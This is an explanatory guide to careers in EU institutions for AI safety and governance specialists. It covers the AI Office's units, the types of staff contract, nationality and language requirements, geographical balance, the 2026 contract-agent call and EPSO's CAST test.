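# Career routes into EU institutions for AI safety and governance specialists

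## Where AI governance jobs in the EU institutions are, and the kinds of contract

The European Union makes binding law on artificial intelligence and, for the most powerful models, enforces it directly against the companies that build them. Most of the people who do this work are at the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes legislation and enforces compliance in certain fields. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, amend and adopt its proposals. Several smaller bodies advise or supervise. Outsiders can join any of these bodies under several types of contract or appointment, and the type determines who selects them, how long the job can last and whether it can become permanent.

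### The AI Act and the body that enforces it

The AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Makers of chatbots and deepfakes must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other AI falls into a minimal-risk tier. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build products on. Providers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access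 to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office does this work for the Commission. It is a directorate (a group of units under one director) inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, not a separate agency. Anyone who joins it therefore signs a contract with the Commission and comes under its staffing rules.

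The AI Office enforces only part of the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it supervises the providers of general-purpose models, the AI systems those providers build on their own models, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle other AI systems. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In one batch, it asked model developers about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another batch went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

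The AI Office's workload is still growing. Since 2 December 2026, it has shared enforcement of a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's total responsibilities at well over 100. Because the office is moving from drafting rules to enforcing them, it now needs people who can test a model or build a case file as well as people who can write policy.

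### Inside the AI Office

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Two of the units do most of the regulatory work. Unit A.2, AI Regulation and Compliance, contributes to investigations and to sanctions for breaches of the Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), which covered the Commission's announcement of the structure. It also coordinates with member states so that the Act applies uniformly across the EU. Unit A.3, AI Safety, deals with the most capable general-purpose models and their systemic risks, meaning harms large enough to spread across the EU.

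The clearest picture of the daily work comes from the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for contract staff, mainly for these two units, that closed in September. Technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff work together in case teams:

- The technologists build the benchmarks and tools for judging what a model can do and how dangerous it is. They run the evaluations and look for infringements, sometimes jointly with national investigators.
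- The lawyers work on the same suspected infringements, and they also help to write guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation.
- Operations staff keep track of each provider under supervision, down to the incoming letters and the missed deadlines.

DG CONNECT places a recruit in A.2 or A.3 according to the person's strengths and its own needs at the time.

The other four units, a majority of those in the AI Office, exist to fund, promote or apply AI. EUbusiness describes three of them. Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme to bring generative AI into European industry. AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy, tracks investment and supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. AI for Societal Good runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling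 and cancer diagnosis. The fourth unit covers AI in health and life science. Someone concerned about catastrophic risk from advanced models who takes the first AI Office post on offer could therefore end up working on research grants.

### The other employers

DG CONNECT also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that work increasingly concerns AI. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation under that law into the social network X over manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), a team of data scientists and social scientists within the Joint Research Centre, provides technical help with cases about platforms' algorithms. The Commission also lists ECAT among those represented on the AI Board, the committee where member states coordinate how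 they apply the AI Act.

The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house scientific service. The Brussels Times' *EU names three new directors in justice, research, and secretariat shake-up* describes it as providing scientific expertise across EU policy areas, so AI is one subject among many there. It suits people who want to stay researchers.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data and, under the AI Act, the AI systems they use. OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, lists it with the AI Office and the national authorities among the bodies that share enforcement of the Act. The EDPS does not supervise the companies that build frontier models, except as suppliers to the institutions.

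Two agencies employ people in related fields, though neither can fine a model provider. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency in Athens, publishes guidance on threats to AI systems and how to secure those systems. The Fundamental Rights Agency in Vienna studies how AI affects rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, and advises the institutions and the member states.

The Parliament and the Council become involved when the law itself is being negotiated, as in 2026, when they agreed amendments to the AI Act. In the Parliament, members have assistants, political groups have policy advisers, and permanent officials staff the committees that examine each bill. In the Council, the general secretariat's permanent staff support the negotiations among governments. National governments set their own negotiating positions, so much of the Council's AI work takes place in ministries and in the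 member states' delegations in Brussels.

### Six ways to hold a job

EUR-Lex's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (1962), in its consolidated version of 1 January 2026, governs most of these jobs. It contains the Staff Regulations, which apply to permanent officials, and the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants (CEOS), which apply to people on contracts. Neither covers seconded experts or trainees. The two main contract categories each have two rows below because the rules differ between agencies and institutions.

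| Status | Who selects | Who pays | Maximum length | Can it become permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | EPSO, the EU's selection office, runs a competition; an institution then recruits from the list of those who passed | The institution | None | It already is |
| Temporary agent in a permanent post | The institution, with EPSO's help if it asks | The institution | Four years, plus one renewal of up to two | No; the holder must become an official |
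| Temporary agent in a post that the budget classes as temporary, or in an agency | The institution or agency | The institution or agency | One fixed-term renewal; any further renewal is open-ended | Yes, as an open-ended contract |
| Contract agent in an institution | EPSO tests; the department chooses | The institution | Six years | No; the holder must pass a competition |
| Contract agent in an agency | The agency, with EPSO's help if it asks | The agency | Up to five years, renewable once for up to five; any further renewal is open-ended | Yes, as an open-ended contract |
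| Seconded national expert | The home employer proposes, the institution accepts | The home employer | Each institution sets its own limit | No |
| Trainee (Blue Book) | The Commission | The Commission | Five months | No |
| Accredited parliamentary assistant | One or more members of the European Parliament | The Parliament | Normally the end of the parliamentary term | No |

Nearly all of these require the citizenship of a member state, with exceptions that a later section takes up.

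An official holds an established post, one listed as permanent in the institution's budget. Graduates enter the administrator scale, which runs from AD 5 to AD 16. AD 5 requires a completed degree of at least three years. AD 7 and above require at least a four-year degree, or a three-year degree and at least a year of relevant experience.

Temporary agents earn on the same scale as officials, but how long they can stay depends more on the legal basis of their contract than on their job title. An institution may put a temporary agent into a permanent post that it has not filled with an official. That person must leave after six years at most, and the contract can be renewed only if it originally provided for renewal. The same limit applies to permanent posts funded from the research budget. If the budget classes the post itself as temporary, the second renewal must be open-ended. Temporary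 agents who work for a commissioner or for a political group in the Parliament have open-ended contracts from the start. The six-year limit applies if the vacancy notice cites Article 2(b) or 2(d).

How long contract agents can stay depends on whether they work for an institution or an agency. The AI Office hires them under Article 3b of the CEOS, for one year at first, with extensions up to a total of six. A researcher who joined unit A.3 on such a contract in January 2027 would have to leave that status by January 2033, regardless of performance. ENISA and the Fundamental Rights Agency hire under Article 3a, which allows a contract to become open-ended after one fixed-term renewal, though graduate-level staff must first show they can work in a third EU language. The EDPS counts as an institution under the Staff Regulations, so its contract agents also face the six-year limit. Time under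 one article does not count towards the limits of the other so, on the face of the text, six years in the AI Office would not use up any of a later contract at ENISA.

Contract agents have one internal route to a permanent post: after three years of service in an institution, they may enter its internal competitions, which are closed to outsiders. Graduate-level contract agents can compete for administrator posts at AD 5 or AD 6 only, whatever their experience. The EUR-Lex text also caps the number who succeed at 5% of the institution's yearly appointments to the staff groups concerned. If an institution made 400 such appointments in a year, at most 20 could go to its contract agents.

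Under the CEOS, even contract agents in function group IV, the graduate level, do advisory and technical tasks supervised by officials or temporary agents. This includes people who run safety evaluations of frontier models. Their judgement can still carry weight, but formal responsibility lies with their supervisor.

### Where insiders think the influence lies

In February 2026, a few current and former Commission staff published *More EAs should consider working for the EU* on the EA Forum, the discussion site for effective altruists, who try to choose careers by how much good they do. The post argues that influence in the Commission depends much more on being in exactly the right unit than on seniority. It says some officials have near-exclusive control over whole chapters of a legislative proposal, or over tens of millions of euros a year, and that fairly junior people can settle technical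 questions, such as what kind of evaluation frontier AI companies must run. It rates most Commission jobs as fairly low in impact. Because outsiders find it hard to tell the units apart, and the first one tends to shape the later career, it recommends talking to people inside before accepting a job.

This ranking is the opinion of people who wrote to recruit others into jobs like their own, and they give no survey or count of decisions to support it. Their remark that most jobs matter little is perhaps the most credible part, since it works against their aim of recruiting. The division of labour inside the AI Office also makes the point about units plausible, since an administrator in A.3 works on model evaluations and a more senior colleague in a funding unit does not.

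According to the post, the most influential jobs in the Parliament are political ones, working for a member or a political group. A commenter who had observed Council officials thought that a few strong ones drove their files, while most played a minor or moderate role.

According to the same source, temporary positions, an estimated third of Commission staff, are often never advertised publicly, so candidates hear of them through contacts. This is plausible because Article 4 of the Staff Regulations doesn't require public advertising. It requires an institution to announce a vacant post to its own staff and, if it cannot fill the post by transfer or promotion, to announce it to the staff of the other institutions or hold an internal competition. The AI Office is a partial exception, since it has published large calls for contract agents. However, the European Commission's 2026 call was for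 entry to a database, which DG CONNECT searches each time a post falls vacant. Anyone can apply to join the database, but the individual openings are not advertised.

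## Nationality, language and the position of British citizens

A staff job in the EU institutions normally requires citizenship of one of the 27 member states, and even long residence in the EU is not enough. The law allows exceptions, but the institutions seldom make them for newcomers, and British citizens have needed one since the United Kingdom left the EU on 31 January 2020. Nationality also matters among EU citizens, though less, because the Commission tries to keep a balance among the member states and can favour citizens of those with too few staff. Candidates must also know two EU languages.

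### The citizenship rule

Article 28(a) of the Staff Regulations requires permanent officials to be nationals of a member state, "unless an exception is authorized by the appointing authority", and to enjoy full rights as citizens. The appointing authority is whoever has the power to appoint people to the post. In the EUR-Lex text, Article 12(2)(a) of the CEOS sets the same condition for temporary agents, but whoever the institution has authorised to conclude contracts can make exceptions. Article 82 applies the condition to contract agents, and Article 128 to parliamentary assistants.

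These articles set no criteria for granting an exception. They contain no list of shortage skills and no quota, so an applicant can't claim to be entitled to an exception. The institution decides, and it can also decline to consider the question. The European Commission's 2026 call for AI Office contract staff made citizenship an eligibility condition for all its profiles and mentioned no exception, even for specialists in model evaluation or in protecting model weights from theft.

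Someone with French and American passports meets the nationality requirement, because Article 28 does not require the French nationality to be the person's only one or the older one. New officials declare a "first nationality", which stays in the personnel system unless they ask to change it, according to the Commission's 2018 report on geographical balance, as reproduced by EU Monitor. That choice affects the statistics on national balance, but not whether the person may be hired.

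Long-term residents without EU citizenship do not qualify. An Indian machine-learning engineer who has spent ten years in Berlin on a permanent residence permit can work for any company in Germany, but cannot take a contract post in the AI Office without an exception. A pending application for German citizenship doesn't help. For the latest AD 5 competition, EPSO (2026) required candidates to be EU citizens on the closing date for applications and to upload an identity card or passport by then.

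A Norwegian is in much the same position as the engineer. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends most single-market law to it, so Norwegians can live and work throughout the EU. But Article 28 refers to EU member states, and Norway is not one. Norwegians have better prospects on routes that the Staff Regulations do not cover, especially secondment, where each institution sets its own nationality conditions.

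### How the Commission used the exception in 2023

The best-documented exception concerned the chief economist of the Commission's competition department, which enforces the law against cartels and abuses of market power. Like the senior technical jobs in the AI Office, the post requires rare expertise, involves advising on cases against large technology companies, and comes with a temporary contract.

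The commissioners decided in March 2023 to open the post to all nationalities. The Commission had never done this for the post before, according to *Midsummer Night's Nightmare* by Renouveau & Démocratie, a staff union that opposed the decision. Eleven people applied and four were eligible, three of them EU citizens. In July, the Commission chose the fourth, Fiona Scott Morton, an American professor at Yale. She was the first person from outside the EU to take such a senior Commission post, according to Imperial College London's *Top US economist under fire taking EU job*, which relays a Politico article.

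Scott Morton's appointment lasted eight days. The leaders of four political groups in the Parliament asked the Commission to reconsider, objecting to her nationality and her past consulting for large technology companies. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, defended the choice before a parliamentary committee on 18 July. She argued that few people in the world had the right combination of skills, and that the job was advisory and carried no power to open or close a case, according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager addresses MEPs’ concerns about integrity and nationality of Fiona Scott*. Five commissioners reportedly asked for a reassessment the next day, and Scott Morton withdrew. When the Commission advertised the post again in March 2024, it restricted applications to Europeans, according to PYMNTS (2024).

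The exception failed because it lacked political support, not because a court struck it down, and other departments will probably be wary of trying the same thing. Renouveau & Démocratie describe earlier exceptions as "extremely limited" but give no count. The Commission decided on the exception before it published the vacancy, so a non-EU candidate can check the notice for a derogation (a formal waiver of the nationality condition). Without one, even a very strong application is likely to fail at the eligibility check.

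### What Brexit changed for British staff

Until Brexit, British citizens could compete for every EU job on the same terms as other EU citizens. Brexit ended that eligibility and raised the question of what happens to serving staff when their country leaves the EU, which the drafters of the rules had hardly needed to consider.

In a legal study, the European Parliament (2017) found that once British staff lost EU citizenship, the institutions could dismiss officials but did not have to, while agents' contracts would end automatically. Both groups could request an exception, but neither could claim a legitimate expectation of staying, since the rules had always allowed termination for loss of nationality.

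Under Article 49 of the Staff Regulations, an institution may require an official who no longer meets the nationality condition to resign, but it must first consult a joint committee of staff and management and hear the official. In 2018, the Commission promised not to use this power except in specific justified cases, such as a conflict of interest or an international obligation. *The British nationality after Brexit*, published by the staff union Union Syndicale, reproduces the text.

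The Commission gave British temporary and contract agents a weaker promise than it gave officials. It said the law required it to examine agents' cases individually, and promised to make "generous and transparent use" of exceptions, judged by the interests of the service. Agents therefore still needed a favourable decision, while officials could assume their jobs were safe except in unusual circumstances.

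The Commission appears to have kept its commitments, and Union Syndicale's *Internal Competitions for UK members* credits both the Juncker and the von der Leyen Commissions with doing so. The union's complaint is about careers, because British staff with no other nationality had learned informally that forthcoming internal competitions would be open only to nationals of member states. These competitions are the main way for temporary staff to become officials without returning to the open competitions, so the exception let people keep their jobs but not move into permanent ones.

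That matters most for contract agents on the type of contract the AI Office uses, because those contracts have a six-year limit. A British agent hired on one in January 2020, days before Brexit, would have reached the limit in January 2026. Even an agent given the most generous treatment would by now have needed a different contract, another exception or another nationality.

British officials have no such time limit, but their numbers are bound to fall. The European Commission's 2018 report on geographical balance found that most British administrators were in grades above AD 9 and that half were older than 50.5 at the start of 2017. Officials normally retire no later than 66, so nearly all of that older half will have left by mid-2032, with few or no British recruits to replace them. Some of the younger half could stay well beyond that.

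The remaining British staff are hard to count because some have taken a second nationality. The Commission's general staff statistics use the first nationality each person has declared, according to the European Commission's *Commission staff* page. In its separate figures on geographical balance, British staff who changed their first nationality after 29 March 2017, when the United Kingdom gave formal notice that it would leave the EU, still count as British unless they prove they have given up British nationality. The same official could therefore be counted as Irish in one set of figures and British in the other.

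### What remains open to British and other non-EU citizens

A British citizen with no other nationality who applies today has no more claim to an exception from the nationality requirement than an American or a Norwegian, because the promises made in 2018 covered only people already in post. Several routes outside the staff rules remain open.

A British citizen who acquires an EU nationality meets the nationality requirement for every post, and for some this mostly involves paperwork. Many people with an Irish parent or grandparent, and most people born in Northern Ireland, are entitled to Irish citizenship. Everyone else depends on the naturalisation law of the country where they live, which usually requires years of residence. The special counting rule for British staff should not affect newcomers, because it applies to serving staff who changed their first nationality. As the rule is written,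 a British-Irish recruit who declares Irish nationality from the start counts as Irish.

The role closest to the AI Office's safety work is a seat on the scientific panel of independent experts, which the AI Act created to advise the office on general-purpose models and alert it to systemic risks. Members are not EU staff, so Article 28 doesn't apply to them. They keep their outside jobs but must be independent of companies that provide AI systems or models. The panel can have up to 60 members, and its rules reserve most of the seats for nationals of the EU and other European Economic Area countries. British and American researchers compete for the rest. The panel suits an established academic who wants some influence on enforcement, but it is of little use to someone looking for a first job in Brussels.

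People earlier in their careers can apply for a Blue Book traineeship, which has a limited number of places for non-EU citizens. It gives five months of experience and contacts, but British trainees cannot move on to a contract post afterwards, as EU citizens can. Secondment can work for people whose employer will keep paying them, and it favours those who already work in a public administration.

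Contract work is another possibility. The European Commission's 2026 call lists procurement and contract management among the tasks of the AI Office's operations staff, which indicates that the office buys outside services. An employee of a firm that carries out evaluations for the office does not become an EU servant and needs no exception from Article 28. A tender may still restrict which countries' companies can bid, particularly for security-sensitive work.

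Under the CEOS, an institution can also engage someone with particular qualifications as a special adviser while they hold another job. Article 5, which defines the role, doesn't mention nationality. That alone doesn't settle whether non-EU experts are eligible, so they would need to ask the institution what conditions it applies. These appointments go to people an institution already wants, so an unknown candidate can hardly plan on getting one.

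Someone in their twenties who is set on working inside the AI Office can realistically either obtain an EU passport or influence the office from outside. The other routes provide experience or a part-time role, but none leads to a staff post without EU citizenship.

### Two languages on paper, mostly English at work

Every candidate for a staff post needs a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The institutions usually interpret these as C1 and B2 on the European scale, roughly advanced and upper intermediate. English is still one of the 24 official languages after Brexit, so it can count as one of the two. Irish is also an official language, so an Irish citizen with good Irish and English meets the requirement without any continental language.

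The rule is no obstacle for most European candidates in AI, because they work in English and have a different mother tongue. It is hardest for people who grew up speaking only English, including many British people who have obtained Irish passports. In the AD 5 competition, EPSO sets the reasoning tests in the candidate's first chosen language. The other tests, which cover knowledge of the EU, digital skills and a written essay, are in the second language and account for 65% of the final score. A Swede can take these in English, but a native English speaker with school French has to take them in French, or else reach C1 in French, so that they can take the reasoning tests in French and the rest in English.

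The legal requirement for a second language is less strict than the test rules, applying only "to the extent necessary for the performance of his duties". Contract agents do not have to take an essay test in that language. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a contract agent to work on the governance of the Commission's own AI systems, required C1 in one language and B2 in another. It also called for excellent written and spoken English, and the selection was to take place in English "and possibly in a second official language". Neither this notice nor the AI Office call required French.

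These notices match general practice. Most Commission drafting is now in English, and English is even more common in technical work on AI because the research literature and the companies use it. French is still used in some departments and in much conversation in Brussels. Someone who joins a model-evaluation team can do the job without French, but may find it useful for dealing with other departments or building the contacts that later job moves depend on.

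Before their first promotion, which can come after two years in the grade, officials must also show that they can work in a third EU language. The institutions must give them access to training for this. An English speaker who reached B2 in French for the competition will then have to learn another EU language.

### Geographical balance

The Staff Regulations restrict jobs to EU citizens, but Article 27 bars the institutions from reserving a post for nationals of any one member state. It also calls for recruitment "on the broadest possible geographical basis". If an institution finds a significant imbalance between nationalities that objective criteria do not explain, it may take corrective measures, but it must still recruit on merit.

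The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 6.11.2025 on the general provisions for implementing Article 27* (2025) turns this into a formula. Each member state has a guiding rate, the minimum share of staff that its nationals would in theory make up:

guiding rate = 0.8 × (the state's share of seats in the European Parliament) + 0.2 × (its share of the EU population)

Germany, for example, has 96 of the 720 seats and a little under 19% of the population. Its guiding rate is about 14.4%. A nationality counts as under-represented when its share of officials in grades AD 5 to AD 8 stays below 80% of its guiding rate for three years, or when its share of officials and temporary agents combined in those grades does so for two years. For Germany, that threshold is about 11.5%.

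Once the Commission's personnel department decides that a nationality needs help, it has four measures available:

- It can make recruiters interview at least one suitable person from an under-represented nationality for each post.
- When two candidates have substantially the same merits, it can have them prefer the one from the under-represented nationality.
- It can weigh the institution's wider interest in balance against the wishes of the department that is hiring.
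- It can set indicative recruitment targets.

All four apply to administrator posts held by officials or temporary agents, but not automatically to contract agents. The personnel department may extend them to graduate-level contract staff only if it finds that imbalances among those staff contribute significantly to a nationality's under-representation among administrators. A Dutch candidate's nationality may therefore lead to an extra interview or decide a tie for a temporary agent post, but it may give no advantage for a contract post in the AI Office.

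The Netherlands is one of 14 states that the European Commission's 2026 vacancy notice listed as under-represented. The others were Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden. The notice strongly encouraged their citizens to apply but stated that recruitment would depend strictly on merit and that "no positions will be reserved for nationals of any specific Member State". The 2023 list had 15 states, including Cyprus and Portugal but not Latvia.

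Nationality appears to have had little formal influence so far on who gets contract jobs. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the use of contract staff* (2025), Italians, Belgians, the French and Spaniards made up 61% of the Commission's contract agents in 2023. Germans, from the largest member state, made up 3.8%. The Commission says it applies no national quotas and attributes the pattern to pay, distance from its offices and the short first contract, for which few people will move across Europe. The share of graduate-level contract agents from the 15 states on the 2023 list rose from 24% to 26% the following year, so the gap is narrowing slowly.

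In 2025 Transformer, a publication covering AI policy, claimed that pressure to balance all 27 EU nationalities had slowed hiring at the AI Office and shrunk its pool of candidates. The article gave no example of a post that stayed empty for this reason. András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant interviewed for the article, did not believe there was a hard requirement and thought an "implicit political desire" for diversity was more likely.

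Baneth's version fits the rules better. The Commission's formal measures target administrators, whereas the AI Office has relied heavily on contract agents for its technical work. Informal pressure could still have mattered, especially for senior appointments, because governments take an interest in them. But a preference among equally good candidates should not delay an appointment by much. The citizenship rule shrinks the pool far more, since it excludes everyone who is not an EU citizen before anyone compares candidates' merits.

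The European Parliament planned a stronger remedy, a selection procedure for Germans only, but then put it on hold, according to Table.Media's *EU institutions* (2026). Such a procedure seems hard to reconcile with Article 27. However, the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, did find geographical imbalances, as well as difficulty in attracting certain specialists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. Solving one problem can make the other harder to solve, because a department that already struggles to find one qualified person has little room to select by nationality.

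### Should the rule bend for scarce technical skills?

The case for more exceptions rests on how few people can evaluate frontier models. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small, and that many of them had left for higher pay in the United States or preferred European AI hubs such as London and Paris to Brussels. Exceptions would let the AI Office hire from outside that pool, including people who already live in the EU. They would need no new legislation, since the CEOS already allow them.

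Vestager's defence of the 2023 appointment also applies to many of these jobs, since contract agents who test models work under supervision and do not decide whether to fine a company. She also denied that nationality necessarily makes a person biased towards their country. Bruegel, a prominent Brussels think tank, took her side in *The unjustified campaign against the nomination of Fiona Scott Morton*.

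Supporters of a looser rule can point to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advertises that for many technical roles it can "work with nearly all nationalities". In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, while the whole AI Office had a little over 125. But the institute also had more money, more freedom over pay and fewer administrative constraints, so its nationality policy alone can't explain its size. The comparison is also limited because the institute, unlike the AI Office, doesn't enforce a law against the companies whose models it tests.

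The case for keeping the rule centres on that difference. Renouveau & Démocratie argue that the EU is a union of states, not a multinational company that hires the best talent from around the world, and that its civil servants need a loyalty to the European project that citizenship expresses. A job at the AI Office involves investigating powerful companies, most of them American, and their home government may object to the result. On this view, the public must be able to trust that investigators answer only to the EU. Members of the Parliament added that the United States requires US citizenship for comparable posts.

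A weakness of the loyalty argument is that citizenship is at best a rough sign of commitment to the EU. The rule accepts a French-American who has spent her whole life in California but rejects an Indian engineer who has lived in Berlin for ten years. The rule also does not address the other objection to Scott Morton, her consulting work, which would have raised the same concern about a German economist. The AI Office applies separate conflict-of-interest rules to its recruits to handle that problem.

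Security is a stronger reason for the citizenship rule. Members of the Parliament argued that the chief economist would need access to confidential information, which requires clearance from a member state. Vestager replied that the job did not require such access and that the Commission already had arrangements for handling classified documents when employing people from outside the EU. That answer may be harder to give for some AI Office posts, where staff may see how a company protects its model weights, or results showing that a model can help with a biological or cyber attack. Yet the 2026 call did not list security clearance among its eligibility conditions, so the Commission does not seem to treat every technical post as sensitive. It could keep the citizenship rule for sensitive posts and relax it for work on published benchmarks or forecasting.

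The effect of such a change is uncertain. In 2023, opening a prestigious economist's post at grade AD 14 to all nationalities raised the number of eligible candidates from three to four. That post is a poor guide to demand for AI jobs, and the AI Office might attract far more candidates from London or Bangalore. But they would face the same salary scales and one-year first contracts that already put off many EU citizens.

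## Contract agent posts in the AI Office

A contract agent post is the most realistic way into the AI Office for someone who evaluates models or does other technical safety work. The office has recruited technologists this way since 2024, and few other EU employers want the same skills. Transformer reported that the office took on 27 technology specialists after two hiring rounds in March and July 2024. The July round was for seconded national experts, and only six of its 20 places were for technology specialists (European Commission, 2024), so contract agents probably made up most of the 27.

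The formal requirements are modest, but DG CONNECT decides whom to contact, and many people who register will never hear from it.

### The call of July 2026

The AI Office's latest large call closed on 8 September 2026. The European Commission estimated that there would be about 40 openings for contract agents in 2027, all to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The office has a little over 140 staff, so 40 recruits would enlarge it by more than a quarter if they all filled new places and nobody left. The openings are uncertain because their funding depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment.

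Candidates chose one of four profiles, and the Commission asked anyone who qualified for several to pick the area they most wanted to work in. It did not say how it would divide the 40 openings among the profiles. It also warned that a recruit's job title and duties could differ from those in the profile.

| Profile | Function group | Minimum education and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | FG IV | Degree of at least three years; no set amount of experience |
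| Legal officer | FG IV | Master's degree in law and two years' relevant experience, or bachelor's degree in law and three years |
| Operations specialist | FG IV | Degree of at least three years; no set amount of experience |
| Paralegal | FG III | Post-secondary diploma in a relevant subject and two years' relevant experience |

EPSO's *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Staff* (2026) lists a three-year degree as the general requirement for FG IV posts in all the institutions. A department may accept professional training of an equivalent level if the interest of the service justifies it, but a self-taught engineer has no right to that exception. According to the European Commission, degrees from outside the EU count only if a member state recognises them. EU citizens who studied machine learning at a British or American university would therefore benefit from having their degrees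 recognised before they receive an offer.

The legal officer's experience must be in EU digital legislation, competition law or product safety law. It must include hands-on work on compliance monitoring, compliance assessments, audits or investigations, in a public authority or for clients who must comply with the rules. Candidates must also know the legal problems that AI and the AI Act raise. A lawyer who has spent three years advising companies on the Digital Services Act would probably qualify, but one who has spent that time writing about AI regulation at a think tank probably would not, however well they know the AI Act.

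### Technical profiles that fit safety work

The Commission divided the technology specialist profile into ten sub-profiles. Candidates could match one or several, or offer a complementary mix of skills. Four of the ten cover most of what people in the field call AI safety:

- AI safety specialists evaluate models and red-team them, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. This sub-profile also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), defences against misuse, and safety monitoring.
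- AI risk-area specialists know a particular kind of harm in depth. The Commission named loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and CBRN threats, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.
- AI security specialists work on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They also assess how much a model could help an attacker.
- Foresight and quantitative analysis experts forecast AI capabilities, build scenarios, and model how regulators and competing companies respond to incentives.

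The remaining six sub-profiles are machine learning, software engineering, sociotechnical research, technical project management, auditing, and AI infrastructure. The infrastructure sub-profile covers chips and the hardware supply chain, so it could suit someone who studies how to govern AI through computing power.

Governance specialists without a technical or legal background have a less obvious route in. The AI Office advertised for policy officers in 2024, but the 2026 call had no such profile. A policy researcher with quantitative skills could apply under foresight, and one who has run surveys or experiments on AI's effects could apply under sociotechnical research. The other option is the operations profile, which calls for people who can coordinate several strands of work at once, ideally with experience of doing so in a regulator. The Commission counts an understanding of AI policy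 as an asset for this profile.

### From registration to offer

Candidates for the AI Office have to deal with both EPSO, which runs the CAST database and its test, and DG CONNECT, which chooses whom to recruit.

1. The candidate creates an EPSO account and registers in CAST for at least one profile in the right function group. Registration has no deadline.
2. The candidate fills in the AI Office's own form before the call closes. DG CONNECT selects only people who have registered in CAST as well, so the form alone is not enough.
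3. Each time a post falls vacant, DG CONNECT searches the forms for the "best matches".
4. EPSO invites those candidates to the CAST test, unless they have already passed it at that level.
5. A panel interviews them, in English and possibly a second language. It may add a written test, a practical exercise or a simulation.
6. The Commission makes an offer, checks the candidate's diplomas and work certificates, and arranges a medical examination. Previous experience determines the starting grade and therefore the pay.

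Steps 4 and 5 can overlap, since the Commission says it may contact people for an interview, a test or both, but nobody can start work without passing the test. The AI Office applies its conflict-of-interest rules, so someone who holds shares in an AI company should raise this early.

CAST has no profile for AI. The FG IV profiles in EPSO's *Contract staff selection procedures always open for registration* include information and communication technology, IT security, law, project management, and political affairs and EU policies. Information and communication technology is the natural choice for a model evaluator, and someone who works on protecting model weights could add IT security. Candidates may register for several profiles, but only once for each function group within a profile. If someone submits a duplicate, EPSO hides their applications from recruiters for a year.

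The language rule is slightly stricter in CAST than in the AI Office's call, because EPSO requires the second language to be English, French or German. An Irish candidate who enters English as the first language therefore needs French or German at B2. Spanish would help only at C1, because the candidate could then enter Spanish as the first language and English as the second.

### The CAST test

The test measures general reasoning and does not cover AI. Candidates take it on a computer in their first language, and every question is multiple choice.

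| Part | Questions | Time | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 20 | 35 minutes | 10 out of 20 |
| Numerical reasoning | 10 | 20 minutes | 10 out of 20, combined with abstract reasoning |
| Abstract reasoning | 10 | 10 minutes | 10 out of 20, combined with numerical reasoning |

In the verbal part, candidates draw conclusions from short texts. In the numerical part they use tables and figures, and in the abstract part they find the pattern in a series of shapes. The abstract part allows the least time, at one minute per question.

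Candidates must reach each of the two pass marks separately. Someone who gets 9 verbal questions right and all 20 of the others fails with 29 out of 40, although a total of 20 is enough if it is split evenly between the two halves. Within the combined numerical and abstract half, a perfect abstract score would make up for getting every numerical question wrong. People who work with numbers all day may therefore gain most from practising the verbal part, because high scores elsewhere can't make up for a low verbal score.

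According to EPSO, recruiters see only whether a candidate passed, so a high score brings no advantage. Someone comfortably above the pass mark may need only a few evenings with EPSO's sample questions. European Documentation Center Differdange's *CAST Your Way into the EU* (2026) also points candidates to the support that member states offer.

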